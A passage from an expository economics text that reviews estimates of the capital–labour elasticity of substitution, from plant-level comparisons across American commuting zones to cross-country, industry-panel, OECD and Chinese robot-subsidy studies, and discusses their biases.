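Here w is the local wage, and the controls are the plant's narrow industry, its age and whether its owner has other plants. A slope of zero would mean σ = 1. In 1987 the cost ratio was about 20 per cent lower where the local wage was about 50 per cent higher, which implies a slope of roughly −0.55 and a σ of roughly 0.45.

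"Local" means one of 722 commuting zones, groups of counties with strong commuting ties. Raval measured wages in each zone from household surveys, after removing the part of pay predicted by education, experience, occupation, industry, sex and race. A second measure, payroll divided by employment at all local establishments, matches the census years exactly but ignores workers' skills. Neither measure comes from the plant's own wage bill, which would let a reporting error enter both sides of the equation and create a spurious relationship.

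Wage gaps between places are persistent, with a correlation of 0.93 between 1990 and 2000. Plants have had years to adapt to them, so the regression estimates a long-run σ.

### Wages that have nothing to do with the factories

Wages may be high in a place because its factories use better technology. The regression would then mix the effect of technology with the response to wages. To avoid this identification problem, Raval used instruments, which are variables that shift the local wage for reasons unrelated to the factories. The regression then uses only the wage differences that the instruments predict.

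The economist Timothy Bartik devised the instrument for outside labour demand, which predicts local job growth by multiplying each industry's share of local employment by its national growth and adding the results. When hospitals expand nationwide, for example, demand for workers rises more in commuting zones where hospitals already employ many people, and factories there have to pay more to keep their workers. Raval left manufacturing out of the calculation so that improvements in local factories could not affect the prediction.

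Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand built instruments from industry pay rather than numbers of jobs. Some industries pay more than others for similar workers. If national trends move a town's employment towards well-paid industries, or raise pay in the industries it already has, its factory workers have better alternatives and can bargain for higher pay. These instruments guard against the same problem by using changes in workers' bargaining power.

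Both of these have the weakness that a boom in another industry may also bring orders to the factories that supply it. Climate and geography do not have this problem. Raval used slope, elevation, humidity, rainfall, sunshine and temperature, but not distance to the coast, because a nearby port affects what a factory can export as well as where people like to live.

The estimates of σ are below. All the columns with instruments use the employers' wage data.

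| Census | No instrument, household wages | No instrument, employers' wages | Outside labour demand | Industry wage premia | Climate and geography | All three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 1992 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1997 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 2002 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
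| 2007 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Every figure is at least five standard errors below one. In 1987 the estimate was also below one in all 19 broad industries, and Raval could reject σ = 1 in 17 of them.

Raval's tests reject the climate variables as valid instruments in all five censuses, and each of the other sets in two. Raval attributes most of the problem to a few climate variables and thinks the violations are small. I find the agreement between the columns more reassuring than that argument, because instruments with quite different weaknesses give estimates within 0.11 of each other in every census.

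### Checks that move the estimate

Buildings cost more where construction wages are higher, so the rental price of capital, r, may be higher in high-wage places, and no instrument for the wage can fix that. Machines trade in a national market, so their prices should vary less with local wages. Using equipment alone, Raval estimated an elasticity of 0.45 for 1987 and 0.47 for 1992, almost the same as the baseline estimates.

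Errors in the capital data matter somewhat more. The main estimates use capital stocks that the Census Bureau builds up from past investment. Replacing them with the book values in companies' accounts lowers σ to between 0.22 and 0.42. Using only plants in the Annual Survey of Manufactures, which have better investment records, gives 0.37 to 0.67. Comparing plants only within the same state, to remove differences in tax and union law, gives 0.31 to 0.48.

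Adding firm fixed effects is the only check that changes the estimates much. Raval compared plants that belong to the same company, which removes differences between companies in borrowing costs or productivity. The estimates rose to between 0.55 and 0.66, about 0.2 above the baseline. Capital may be cheaper for firms in high-wage places, which would make the baseline too low, or large companies may pay similar wages everywhere, which would make the fixed-effects estimates too high. Oberfield and Raval lean towards the second explanation, because wage gaps between places are smaller among plants of the same firm than among plants in general.

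### Why most of the errors push the estimate towards one

The slope of the regression is σ − 1, so anything that weakens the link between the measured wage and the plant's cost ratio flattens the slope and moves the estimate of σ towards 1.

Unmeasured differences in workers' skill do this, as they do in the labour-demand equation. If ρ is the fraction of the local wage gap that is not a real difference in the cost of labour, the regression yields

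estimated σ = 1 − (1 − ρ)(1 − σ)

If ρ is 0.25, a true σ of 0.4 is estimated as 0.55, and a true σ of 1.25 is estimated as 1.19. Both estimates are closer to one than the true values, but an estimate cannot cross one unless ρ exceeds one.

Most of the problems discussed by Raval and by Oberfield and Raval have this form. Examples are technology that raises the efficiency of labour in high-wage places, and uniform pay within a company, which makes local wages exaggerate the wage differences between its plants. The table shows the size of the skill effect. Estimates based on employers' wages, which are not adjusted for skill, are about 0.13 higher on average than those based on household wages, which are.

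Plants' choice of location also pushes the estimate up if plants that need many workers move to low-wage towns. The regression counts these moves as substitution, although plants could not avoid a nationwide wage rise by moving within the country. To check for this, Raval looked at ten industries with plants almost everywhere, including ready-mixed concrete, which is not shipped far. Their average σ was 0.40 in 1987, 0.51 in 1992 and 0.38 in 1997, close to the estimates for all industries.

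The most serious assumption is that r, the rental price of capital, is the same across an industry, because this could hide a σ above one. If the true cost of borrowing rose by κ per cent for each one per cent increase in the local wage, the estimate would be σ(1 − κ). For a σ just above one to produce an estimate of 0.45, κ would have to be about 0.55, with borrowing costs rising more than half as fast as wages from one American town to the next. That is hard to believe in a national capital market, and the estimates are still 0.66 or less with firm fixed effects, which remove borrowing costs specific to a company.

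### From one plant to the whole sector

Two packing plants compete, one relying mostly on machines and the other mostly on workers. When wages rise, both buy some machines. Costs rise by less at the plant that relies on machines, so it can undercut its rival and take some of its customers. Capital per worker in the two plants together therefore rises by more than the plant-level σ would suggest.

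Oberfield and Raval turned this into a formula, building on work by Kazuo Sato. Let s_i be capital's share of the combined cost of capital and labour at plant i, and let ω_i be that plant's share of the sector's total spending on the two. Capital's share for the sector is then the weighted average

s_K = Σ ω_i s_i

When the relative wage rises by one per cent, each plant changes its mix of capital and labour, and s_i changes by (σ − 1)s_i(1 − s_i) percentage points. This is the definition of σ, written in terms of shares.

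The weights also change. The unit cost of plant i falls by (s_i − s_K) per cent relative to the average plant. If the plant passes the saving on to customers, it sells ε(s_i − s_K) per cent more, where ε is the elasticity of demand for its output. Its price is (s_i − s_K) per cent lower, so its revenue and its spending on inputs rise by (ε − 1)(s_i − s_K) per cent.

Let V = Σ ω_i(s_i − s_K)², which is the variance of capital shares across plants. Adding up both kinds of change gives

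s_K(1 − s_K)(σ_agg − 1) = (σ − 1)[s_K(1 − s_K) − V] + (ε − 1)V

Dividing by s_K(1 − s_K), and writing χ for V/[s_K(1 − s_K)], leaves

σ_agg = (1 − χ)σ + χε

The aggregate elasticity is a weighted average of how easily a plant swaps workers for machines and how easily customers switch from one plant's products to another's. The weight χ measures how unevenly plants use capital. It is zero if all plants have the same capital share, and one if some plants use only machines and the rest use only workers. For two plants of equal size, χ is about 0.05 if their capital shares are 20 and 40 per cent, and about 0.19 if the shares are 10 and 50 per cent.

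Oberfield and Raval found an average χ of about 0.1 across American manufacturing industries in 1987, and none above 0.2. With χ = 0.1, σ = 0.45 and ε = 3,

σ_agg = 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.405 + 0.3 ≈ 0.7

Customers moving between plants contribute 0.3 of that 0.7. If σ were 0.6, as the estimates with firm fixed effects suggest, the sector's elasticity would be 0.84.

#### What materials do to the ε term

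The 3 in this example is not the customers' elasticity, ε, which Oberfield and Raval inferred from prices. A profit-maximising plant charges ε/(ε − 1) times its cost, so revenue 25 per cent above cost implies an ε of 5, the average in 1987.

But plants also buy materials, which made up about half of their costs, so an advantage in capital and labour costs moves a plant's price by only about half as much. A plant can also respond to higher wages by buying more parts from suppliers. The full formula replaces ε with (1 − μ)ε + μζ, where μ is an average of materials' share of total cost and ζ is the elasticity of substitution between materials and the plant's own capital and labour. Oberfield and Raval used the same local wage differences to estimate ζ at 1.03 for 1987 and between 0.57 and 0.83 for later censuses. For 1987, the expression is about 0.48 × 5 + 0.52 × 1.03, or 2.9. Using 5 instead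 of 2.9 would have given a sector elasticity of 0.9.

They then applied the same logic to customers moving between industries. This movement adds little to the sector's elasticity, because the industry demand elasticity η is only about one and capital shares differ less between industries than within them.

#### The sector estimates

Oberfield and Raval estimated that the elasticity for manufacturing as a whole was 0.72 in 1987 and 0.54 in 2007. About half of the decline comes from the fall in the average ε from 5.0 to 3.3, which in their method means revenue rose from about 25 to about 43 per cent above cost. When they held the elasticities at their 1997 values and let only the mix of plants change, σ_agg fell from 0.60 in 1972 to 0.54 in 2007. I would not rely on the trend, because in their 2014 draft the sector's elasticity rose slightly over the same period, from 0.67 to 0.73.

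The estimated level of σ is more robust. Higher wages may also cause labour-intensive plants to close and capital-intensive ones to open, but this needs no further addition because comparing places already captures it: the plants in a high-wage town are the ones that opened there and survived. Oberfield and Raval conclude that their method gives an upper bound, averaging 0.65. For a lower bound, they followed individual plants from census to census and found a long-run σ of 0.34 within the same plant, which implies at least 0.35 for the sector.

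The later paper *Linearity, Geometry, and Substitution in Aggregate Production* (2023) studies the idea in a more general setting, where the economy allocates inputs across producers to maximise total output. Over some ranges, producers can absorb extra capital just by changing their scale, without changing their mix of inputs. In Oberfield and Raval's model, reallocation is much smaller because customers are reluctant to switch producers, which ε captures.

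### Why Houthakker's result does not apply here

The plant and sector elasticities could in principle differ greatly. In Houthakker's example, each plant needs a fixed amount of labour and capital per unit of output and runs only if the selling price covers the cost of both. Houthakker assumed that plants' efficiency in using each input follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few plants are far more efficient than the rest.

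This kind of distribution keeps its shape when everything in it is multiplied by the same number. If a plant spends 40 per cent of its selling price on wages and 30 per cent on capital, a 10 per cent wage rise takes the wage figure to 44 per cent. Some labour-intensive plants can no longer cover their costs and close, but the spread of wage and capital percentages among the plants still running is the same as before. The ratio of total wage spending to total capital spending is therefore unchanged, so the sector behaves like a Cobb–Douglas function, with σ_agg = 1, although σ is zero in every plant.

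David Levhari pointed out in 1968 that the result depends on the assumed distribution. Oberfield and Raval measured the actual one. In their formula, plants with σ = 0 add up to a sector elasticity of one only if χε = 1, which requires χ to be a third when ε = 3. The measured χ of 0.1 would give a sector elasticity of 0.3. With σ at 0.45, the sector would reach one only if χ were about 0.22, which is higher than in any industry in 1987. They calculate that even a χ of 0.2 would require the ratio of capital cost to labour cost to vary more than three times as widely across plants as it does.

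The 2014 draft by Oberfield and Raval applied the method to manufacturing censuses in other countries and found sector elasticities of 0.81 for Chile, 0.84 for Colombia and 1.15 for India. They attribute higher figures to greater variation in capital shares, which policies and market frictions can cause. With σ = 0.45 and ε = 3, a sector elasticity of 1.15 needs a χ of about 0.27. On these estimates, cheaper capital would raise labour's share in the United States, where the elasticity is below one, and lower it in India, where it is above one.

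### The fall in labour's share since 1970

Labour's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from about 73 per cent in 1970 to 55 per cent in 2011, and more than half of the drop came after 2000. Oberfield and Raval used their estimates of σ_agg to split the change into the effect of changes in w/r and everything else, which they call the bias of technical change.

Wages rose relative to the rental price of capital over the period. With σ_agg below one, Oberfield and Raval estimate that this raised labour's share by about 0.10 percentage points a year up to 1999 and 0.08 a year afterwards, or roughly four points over forty years. Labour's share fell despite this, so the bias of technical change has to account for more than the whole decline. They estimate that the bias lowered labour's share by 20 points between 1970 and 2010, with about half of that after 2000.

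The size of the bias depends heavily on the elasticity. If σ_agg were 2, the bias would be only 7 points, and changes in factor prices would explain most of the fall. The timing is a better argument because it does not require a particular value of σ_agg. Labour's share fell much faster after 2000, but the trend in relative factor prices did not change, and the bias accelerates after 2000 even when σ_agg is 2. Cheaper or more plentiful capital alone does not easily explain this pattern.

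Slower wage growth explains a little of the fall in labour's share. Oberfield and Raval calculate that the share in 2010 would have been 59 per cent instead of 55 if manufacturing wages had kept growing at their 1954 to 1969 pace.

The "bias of technical change" is a residual, so it captures more than technical change. It includes the effects of automation, but also those of offshoring, trade barriers, shifts in demand between industries and higher profits, because labour's share is measured as a fraction of value added, which includes profit. The decomposition is good evidence that something other than factor prices reduced labour's share, but weak evidence that automation was the cause.

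### New machines and nationwide wage changes

All the plants in a given census could choose from roughly the same machines, so comparing them shows how firms choose among existing techniques. It leaves out any new machine that a lasting rise in wages might lead someone to invent. If inventions spread across the whole country, high-wage and low-wage towns both get them, and the comparison does not capture any of their effect.

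In the supplement, Oberfield and Raval model inventors who work on whichever input has the larger market. When σ_agg is below one, a wage rise increases spending on labour relative to capital, so inventors develop more products that complement labour. These make effective labour cheaper, and because labour and capital are gross complements, relative spending on labour falls part of the way back. The long-run elasticity therefore lies between the short-run estimate and one. A sector with a short-run elasticity of 0.6 might have a long-run elasticity of 0.7 or 0.8.

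The model does not address machines that plants adopt for reasons unrelated to wages and that take over tasks people did. Acemoglu and Restrepo would call this automation, and in the decomposition of labour's share it counts as bias.

A local wage gap may also differ from a national wage rise in other ways. A company might run all its plants with the same mix of machines and workers, in which case comparing towns would understate σ. Oberfield and Raval found, however, that plants in multi-plant firms respond to local wages no less than other plants do. They also tested whether wages elsewhere in the state affect a plant's cost shares, as they would if plants relocated or new techniques spread to neighbouring towns, and could not reject a net effect of zero. Opposing effects could still be cancelling out, and no regional comparison can detect an invention that reaches the whole world at once.

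## Cheaper investment goods across countries: an estimate of 1.25 and its critics

Comparisons of American towns show how plants respond to wage differences, but they don't show the effect of machines getting cheaper across a whole country at once. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2013) compares countries instead. It estimates σ at about 1.25 and attributes roughly half of the worldwide fall in labour's share since 1975 to cheaper investment goods.

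### Labour's share and the price of machines in 59 countries

Karabarbounis and Neiman collected national accounts for 59 countries, each with at least 15 years of data between 1975 and 2012. They measured labour's share as corporations' pay to employees divided by their gross value added, before deducting depreciation. Limiting the measure to corporations avoids having to guess how much of a shopkeeper's income is a wage and how much is a return on the shop. Labour's share fell in 42 countries and rose in 17, and the global share fell from about 64 to 59 per cent. Over the same period, machinery, computers and buildings became about 25 per cent cheaper relative to consumer goods.

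The link between P and labour's share comes from the capital-demand equation, in which a one per cent fall in the rental price of capital, r, raises capital per unit of output by σ per cent. Capital's share of value added is r times capital divided by output, so

percentage change in capital's share = (1 − σ) × percentage change in r

Few countries publish r. Karabarbounis and Neiman therefore assumed that each country's interest and depreciation rates were the same at the end of the period as at the start, in which case r changes by the same percentage as P. If there are also no pure profits, labour receives whatever capital does not. That gives the regression they ran, with one observation per country:

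(change in labour's share) / (capital's share) = c + (σ − 1) × (percentage change in P) + error

Suppose capital receives 40 per cent of value added in two countries. Investment goods become 20 per cent cheaper in one and 10 per cent cheaper in the other, while labour's share falls by 2 points and 1 point. Dividing these falls by capital's share gives 5 and 2.5 per cent. An extra 10 per cent fall in the price of investment goods therefore goes with an extra 2.5 per cent fall in the scaled labour share, so σ − 1 is 0.25 and σ is 1.25. If σ were below one, labour's share would have fallen less, or risen more, in the country where investment goods became cheaper faster.

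The constant c absorbs changes common to all countries. If labour's share had fallen equally in every country, regardless of how P changed, the regression would have given a σ of exactly one. The estimate therefore does not depend on the worldwide decline it is meant to explain, which is a strength of the design.

The estimate from 58 countries was 1.25, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.38. Three other combinations of data sources gave 1.20, 1.29 and 1.31, and two regressions comparing industries across 14 rich countries gave 1.17 and 1.49. With an elasticity of 1.25 and a capital share of 40 per cent, a 25 per cent fall in P, the relative price of investment goods, lowers labour's share by 0.4 × (1.25 − 1) × 25 = 2.5 percentage points. This is half of the observed global decline of 5 points.

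#### Profits and technology

Even with σ equal to one, labour's share could have fallen most where machines got cheapest if profit margins rose most there. Capital's share would then have fallen by the same percentage as labour's. Karabarbounis and Neiman inferred capital's share from investment spending and found that the two shares did not move together in this way. Allowing for margins left their estimate of σ almost unchanged, although margins did rise and explain part of the fall in labour's share that cheaper capital does not.

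Technology is harder to rule out, because nobody observes the efficiency of capital. Karabarbounis and Neiman give a formula for the resulting error. Under that formula, a true σ of 0.6 would produce an estimate of 1.25 only if capital's efficiency grew about 1.6 percentage points a year faster in countries where P grew one point a year faster. Machines would then have improved most where they became relatively more expensive. Using overall productivity growth as a stand-in for growth in capital's efficiency, Karabarbounis and Neiman found a weak relationship in the opposite direction, which implies a true σ of 1.20. Overall productivity is a crude stand-in, but technology alone seems unlikely to have moved the estimate from well below one to well above it.

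The choice of data is a more serious problem. When Karabarbounis and Neiman replaced the corporate labour share with the share for the whole economy, its relationship with the relative price of investment goods was no longer statistically significant. They reasonably argue that the corporate figures are better, but the result is fragile if it depends on them.

### What the price of a machine leaves out

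Glover and Short (2019) used the same data in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?* and objected to treating the rental rate of capital, r, and the price of investment goods, P, as interchangeable. Suppose an owner buys a machine for 100, the interest rate is 5 per cent and the machine wears out by 10 per cent a year. If machine prices are steady, the owner needs a yearly rent of 15 to break even. If prices fall by 5 per cent during the year, the worn machine is worth 85.50 instead of 90 at the end of it, and the owner needs a rent of 19.50.

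The ratio of rent to price therefore depends on how fast the price is falling. If the price falls quickly and then levels off, the rent falls by more than the price does. Interest rates add to this effect. Households that expect to consume more next year save only if the return is high, so interest rates are high while cheaper machines are raising consumption and fall as that growth fades.

A researcher who looks only at P in such a country sees a small price fall next to a large change in labour's share, and infers a σ too far from one. Glover and Short corrected r with data on consumption growth. They also tried different estimators and samples:

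| Version of the regression | Average σ |
|---|---|
| Karabarbounis and Neiman's original | 1.26 |
| Same countries and weights, corrected r | 1.11 |
| Same countries, corrected r, no down-weighting of outliers | 1.07 |
| Original method, countries with at least 10 years of data | 1.01 |
| Original method, countries with at least 20 years of data | 0.95 |
| Glover and Short's preferred version, at least 10 years of data | 0.97 |

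The fourth row is the most damaging to the original estimate. It keeps the uncorrected r and the original method but lowers the minimum length of a country's data from 15 years to 10, and this change alone removes the whole effect. Karabarbounis and Neiman could defend their stricter rule, because shorter series are noisier and noise in P biases this regression's estimate of σ towards one. But raising the minimum to 20 years does not bring the effect back, although those estimates are imprecise.

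The estimate also depends on the treatment of outliers. Karabarbounis and Neiman used a method that gives little weight to countries far from the fitted line, mainly Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Niger. With equal weights, the correlation between trends in the relative price of investment goods and in labour's share across the countries in their sample is 0.02 with one source of price data and 0.24 with the other.

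Correcting r is Glover and Short's main theoretical point, but it probably matters less than it appears from the table. By their formula, omitting the correction exaggerates the distance of σ from one by a factor of about 1.8 in their larger sample. In Karabarbounis and Neiman's sample, the omitted term hardly moves with P, and the factor is only 1.2 to 1.3, so the correction would lower 1.26 to about 1.21. Some of the drop to 1.11 may instead come from errors in the consumption data, because Glover and Short used P to filter out such errors only in their other corrected versions. The correction also cannot move an estimate from one side of one to the other, because the bias it removes only exaggerates the distance from one.

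With σ at 0.97, cheaper capital would have raised labour's share by about half a point between 1976 and 2010, but in Glover and Short's data the share fell by 8.5 points. Their result is strong evidence against an elasticity of 1.25, but weaker evidence for any particular value below one. Noise in the price data biases estimates towards one, whether the true value is above or below it, and Glover and Short acknowledge that better data would probably move most of their estimates further below one.

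### Keeping only the slow movements

*The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model* (Chirinko and Mallick, 2017) also estimates long-run responses, but within one country, and finds an elasticity of 0.40. It uses data on 35 American industries from 1960 to 2005. The regression relates growth in each industry's capital–output ratio to growth in its rental price of capital relative to the price of its output. A separate constant for each year removes anything that affected all industries alike. The 2014 working paper, *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, Long-Run Growth, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, gives the details.

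Firms replace machines slowly, so they react little to a brief fall in r, and this makes substitution look weak in a regression on yearly data. Chirinko and Mallick therefore used a low-pass filter, which treats a series as a sum of waves of different lengths and keeps only the low-frequency ones. They set the cut-off at eight years, so the filter kept only waves that take longer than that to repeat.

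The filter replaces each year's value with a weighted average of that year and its neighbours. The filtered value for 1990 puts about 23 per cent of the weight on 1990, 20 per cent each on 1989 and 1991, 13.5 per cent each on 1988 and 1992, and 5 per cent each on 1987 and 1993. A fluctuation that repeats every four years almost disappears because its peaks and troughs cancel out, while a twenty-year swing keeps nearly nine-tenths of its size.

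Chirinko and Mallick estimated σ at 0.23 with unfiltered data and 0.41 with filtered data. When they reversed the filter to keep only the short waves, σ was 0.19, which supports their view that temporary price changes bias ordinary estimates downwards. Raising the cut-off from eight years to twenty made no difference with a seven-year average, but σ rose to 0.51 with an eleven-year one. The 0.41 estimate may therefore still leave out some very slow substitution.

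Estimating each industry separately gave elasticities of 0.08 for food products, 0.21 for chemicals and 0.56 for primary metals. The figure for manufacturing as a whole was 0.39, close to the plant-level estimates from American towns and below the sector-wide estimates of 0.5 to 0.7. Weighting all 35 industries by their capital gave a higher figure, 0.66, mainly because industries outside manufacturing, such as finance and property, had higher elasticities.

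Random errors in r pull this estimate towards zero rather than towards one, because the slope here is σ itself. Chirinko and Mallick calculate that errors would have to account for about 60 per cent of the variation in their filtered price series for a true σ of one to appear as 0.4. That seems too much, because the filter has already removed most year-to-year noise. Replacing output with value added raised the estimate to 0.54, and using tax rates as an instrument for r raised it to 0.45.

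This design shares a limitation with the comparison of towns. The yearly constants remove any fall in the price of capital shared by all industries, so the regression cannot measure how the whole economy responded to it.

### Piketty's estimate and the deduction for depreciation

Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) contains another well-known estimate above one, between 1.3 and 1.6. Piketty used long-run data that he and Gabriel Zucman had assembled for eight rich countries, where both the ratio of capital to income and capital's share of income had risen for several decades. When the ratio rises by one per cent, capital's share changes by 1 − 1/σ per cent, so σ must exceed one if both rise together.

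Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, pointed out that Piketty's elasticity is not the one other economists estimate. Piketty subtracts depreciation from income. Nearly all other estimates, including every estimate discussed so far, are gross, meaning that they leave depreciation in. The two are related by

net σ = gross σ × (net return / gross return) × (gross output / net output)

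Rognlie's example uses American figures. Capital earns 5 per cent a year after depreciation of 4 per cent, so its gross return is 9 per cent. Gross output is 1.19 times net output. Net σ is therefore about 0.66 times gross σ (0.05/0.09 × 1.19), so a net σ of 1.5 requires a gross σ of about 2.27. Piketty's net range of 1.3 to 1.6 corresponds to a gross range of roughly 2.0 to 2.4.

The net figure is lower because depreciation does not fall when returns do. If the gross return falls from 10 to 9 per cent and depreciation stays at 5, the gross return falls by a tenth, but the net return falls from 5 to 4 per cent, or by a fifth. Additional capital therefore affects owners' net income less favourably than their gross income.

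Applying the same factor to 1.25 gives a net σ of about 0.83. So even if Karabarbounis and Neiman are right, capital's net share would fall in an economy that saves more and builds up capital, the opposite of Piketty's prediction. Rognlie (2015) points out in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* that Piketty's account needs a net elasticity above one, whereas Karabarbounis and Neiman's needs only a gross elasticity above one, which Rognlie considers more plausible but still unlikely.

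The appropriate measure depends on the question. The gross elasticity is the relevant one for a firm choosing between a machine and a worker, because the firm has to pay for the machine's wear. The net share is closer to what owners can spend. In a reply to this debate, Karabarbounis and Neiman argued that whether the gross or net share is the better guide to inequality while an economy is adjusting depends on the type of shock it is adjusting to.

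Rognlie's other objection concerns Piketty's data. Piketty's inference assumes that the price of capital stays constant relative to other goods, but rising prices account for nearly all of the increase in the capital–income ratio. When land becomes scarce, house prices and rents rise, so the value of capital and the income from it go up together at any σ. Housing accounts for almost the entire long-run rise in both, which makes the resulting estimate of little use for manufacturing. In the G7 countries between 1948 and 2010, Rognlie found that housing's part of the net capital share rose from about 3 to 9 per cent of income, while the contribution of all other sectors was flat or slightly negative.

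### Recent estimates for OECD countries

In *OECD labour share trends* (2025), Del Río and Rebelo estimated the production function jointly with the demand equations for capital and labour, separately for each of 29 OECD countries. They found σ below one in most countries. Firms accumulated more capital per worker in every country, which on average raised labour's share by 0.28 per cent a year, while biased technical change lowered it by 0.33 per cent a year.

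Surprisingly, in their model labour became more efficient and capital less efficient in nearly every country. With σ below one, less efficient capital is effectively scarcer, so its owners receive a larger share of income. With Karabarbounis and Neiman's σ of 1.25, capital's efficiency instead has to rise by an average of 0.9 per cent a year to explain the changes in labour's share that cheaper capital does not. As the impossibility theorem would lead one to expect, the two accounts explain much the same decline in labour's share with opposite changes in capital's efficiency, which nobody observes. Del Río and Rebelo get an estimate by assuming that efficiency follows a steady or smoothly changing path. For Canada, a similar method gave Stewart and Li estimates from 0.92 to 2.22.

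Biased technical change fits the path of labour's share well in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Spain, Sweden, Finland, Belgium, Ireland, Estonia and Slovenia. It does not fit the path in Germany, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands or Slovakia. In those countries Del Río and Rebelo assign a large role to the gap between what an extra worker produces and what the worker is paid, which reflects profit margins, taxes and hiring costs. Japan and Canada are in between.

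The evidence for cheaper capital is weaker than for either of these explanations. In 2017 the International Monetary Fund found that falling investment prices were associated with a falling labour share in developed countries and a rising one in emerging economies. When Glover and Short repeated that analysis with their corrected r, the effect for developed countries halved and was no longer statistically significant. Their own estimates of σ were 1.03 for developed and 0.96 for emerging economies, too close to distinguish.

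Feder (2025), in *Disentangling neutral, directional, and complementarity effects of technological change*, let σ change from year to year in growth accounts for 32 OECD countries from 1994 to 2019, and found that σ varied substantially over time and between countries. Changes in σ contributed noticeably to economic growth in Canada, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and increasingly do so in Australia, Japan and the United States. Feder describes the method as indirect accounting and does not claim to identify the causes. Still, such variation calls into question the common σ that Karabarbounis and Neiman describe as the only substantial restriction in their estimates. If countries differ, their 1.25 is at best an average that may not describe any particular country, which is one reason to estimate σ country by country with Bayesian methods.

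### What an elasticity above one in manufacturing would require

Karabarbounis and Neiman's country regressions cover all corporations, and their industry regressions impose a single σ on ten industries, including manufacturing, so neither gives a separate estimate for manufacturing. For 1.25 to hold for manufacturing, the sector's elasticity would have to be far higher than that of its individual plants.

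Customers switching between plants could raise the sector's elasticity to 1.25 if plants differed enough in how much capital they use. With a plant elasticity of 0.45 and a demand term of 3, Oberfield and Raval's formula gives 1.25 only when χ, the measure of these differences, is about 0.31. That is well above anything they found in American industries, but their estimate for India comes close. An elasticity above one is therefore more believable for manufacturing in countries where plants differ widely in their use of capital.

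New technology could also explain why comparing countries gives a higher estimate than comparing towns. If cheaper capital leads engineers to design machines for tasks that people used to do, a comparison of countries over decades would pick up an effect that the comparison of towns misses. But invention would have to respond strongly to the price of capital. In Daron Acemoglu's model, which Karabarbounis and Neiman cite on this point, invention shifts towards the more abundant input only if σ is already above one. In Oberfield and Raval's version, invention cannot raise σ from below one to above one.

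Alternatively, the high elasticity might apply only to equipment. Buildings have not become cheaper in the way computers have, and labour may substitute closely for computers but poorly for buildings. Rognlie found that cheaper investment goods can lower labour's share in a model where labour and equipment are close substitutes. But the model also implies that the value of equipment rose relative to income, and in American data it did not. Raval also estimated an elasticity of only 0.45 for equipment in American factories. To test the idea further, researchers need cases where machines became cheaper for some manufacturers and not for others, for reasons unrelated to the manufacturers' own technology.

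## Automation machinery in China and equipment tax breaks in the United States

Two government programmes made machines cheaper for some manufacturers than for others, which helps separate the effect of equipment from that of capital in general. Chinese cities subsidised robots and computer-controlled machine tools from about 2015. The United States let firms deduct equipment costs from taxable income sooner, starting in 2001. A study of the Chinese programme estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and automation capital at 3.8. A study of the American programme finds that plants with cheaper equipment hired at least as fast as they invested.

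### Robot subsidies in China

China had 25 robots per 10,000 workers in 2013 and 187 in 2019, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *How the Policy-Induced Price of Industrial Robots Affects Labor Shares*. Made in China 2025, an industrial programme that left the details to local governments, contributed to the increase. Some cities subsidised only Chinese-made robots, some capped their budgets so that late applicants got nothing, and many covered only certain industries. Similar firms therefore paid different prices for the same machine.

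*The Future of Labor* (Cheng, Drozd and colleagues, 2021) used those differences to estimate σ_M, the elasticity of substitution between labour and automation capital. The data come from a 2018 survey of 1,618 manufacturers in five provinces, covering 2015 to 2017. The survey recorded spending on robots and computer-controlled machines separately from other equipment, along with the subsidy for each. The Philadelphia Fed's page for the paper still gives the March 2021 version, so 3.8 remains the current estimate of σ_M.

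#### From a subsidy to an elasticity

In the model, a firm can do its production work with workers and ordinary equipment, or with automation machines that need no workers. Cheng and colleagues give the example of nailing two pieces of material together, which a worker with a hammer or a hammering robot can do. Managers, sales staff and buildings support either method. In this example, σ_M is therefore the elasticity of substitution between the robot and the worker with the hammer.

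When automation machines become one per cent cheaper, spending on them relative to spending on the traditional method rises by (σ_M − 1) per cent. Nobody has reliable figures for the stock of automation machines, but the labour share (here, of value added) reveals the spending ratio. Let LS be the firm's labour share, LS_P the part that goes to production workers, and LS_0 the share the firm would have without automation. Then

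spending on automation / spending on the traditional method = (LS_0 − LS) / LS_P

Among the automating firms, LS was 48.5 per cent and LS_P was 34.5 per cent. Cheng and colleagues set LS_0 at 60 per cent. The ratio of automation machine costs to production labour costs is then (60 − 48.5)/34.5, or one third, so the machines account for a quarter of the cost of production work.

1. A first regression relates each firm's 2017 spending on automation machines, per production worker, to the average subsidy rate in its city and industry. It has a separate constant for each city and each industry, so a city that is generous to everyone does not affect the result. One extra percentage point of subsidy raises spending by 0.071 units.
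2. A second regression relates the change in the firm's labour share between 2015 and 2017 to the spending that the subsidy predicts. Each extra unit lowers the share by 3.77 percentage points.
3. Multiplying the two gives the effect of one point of subsidy on the labour share, a fall of 0.27 points. The units of spending cancel.
4. A fall of 0.27 points raises the spending ratio by about 3.1 per cent. One more point of subsidy lowers the price by about 1.12 per cent, because a firm with the average subsidy was already paying only 89 per cent of the list price. Dividing 3.1 by 1.12 gives σ_M − 1 = 2.76, so σ_M is 3.76.

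The last step depends on LS_0, which nobody can observe. Cheng and colleagues chose 60 per cent because their model then matches the growth of automating firms. With 66 per cent, a textbook figure, σ_M is 3.05. With 57 per cent, the labour share in Chinese manufacturing in 1997, it would be about 4.5. σ_M is above one for any choice of LS_0, because in this model a subsidy lowers the labour share only if σ_M is above one.

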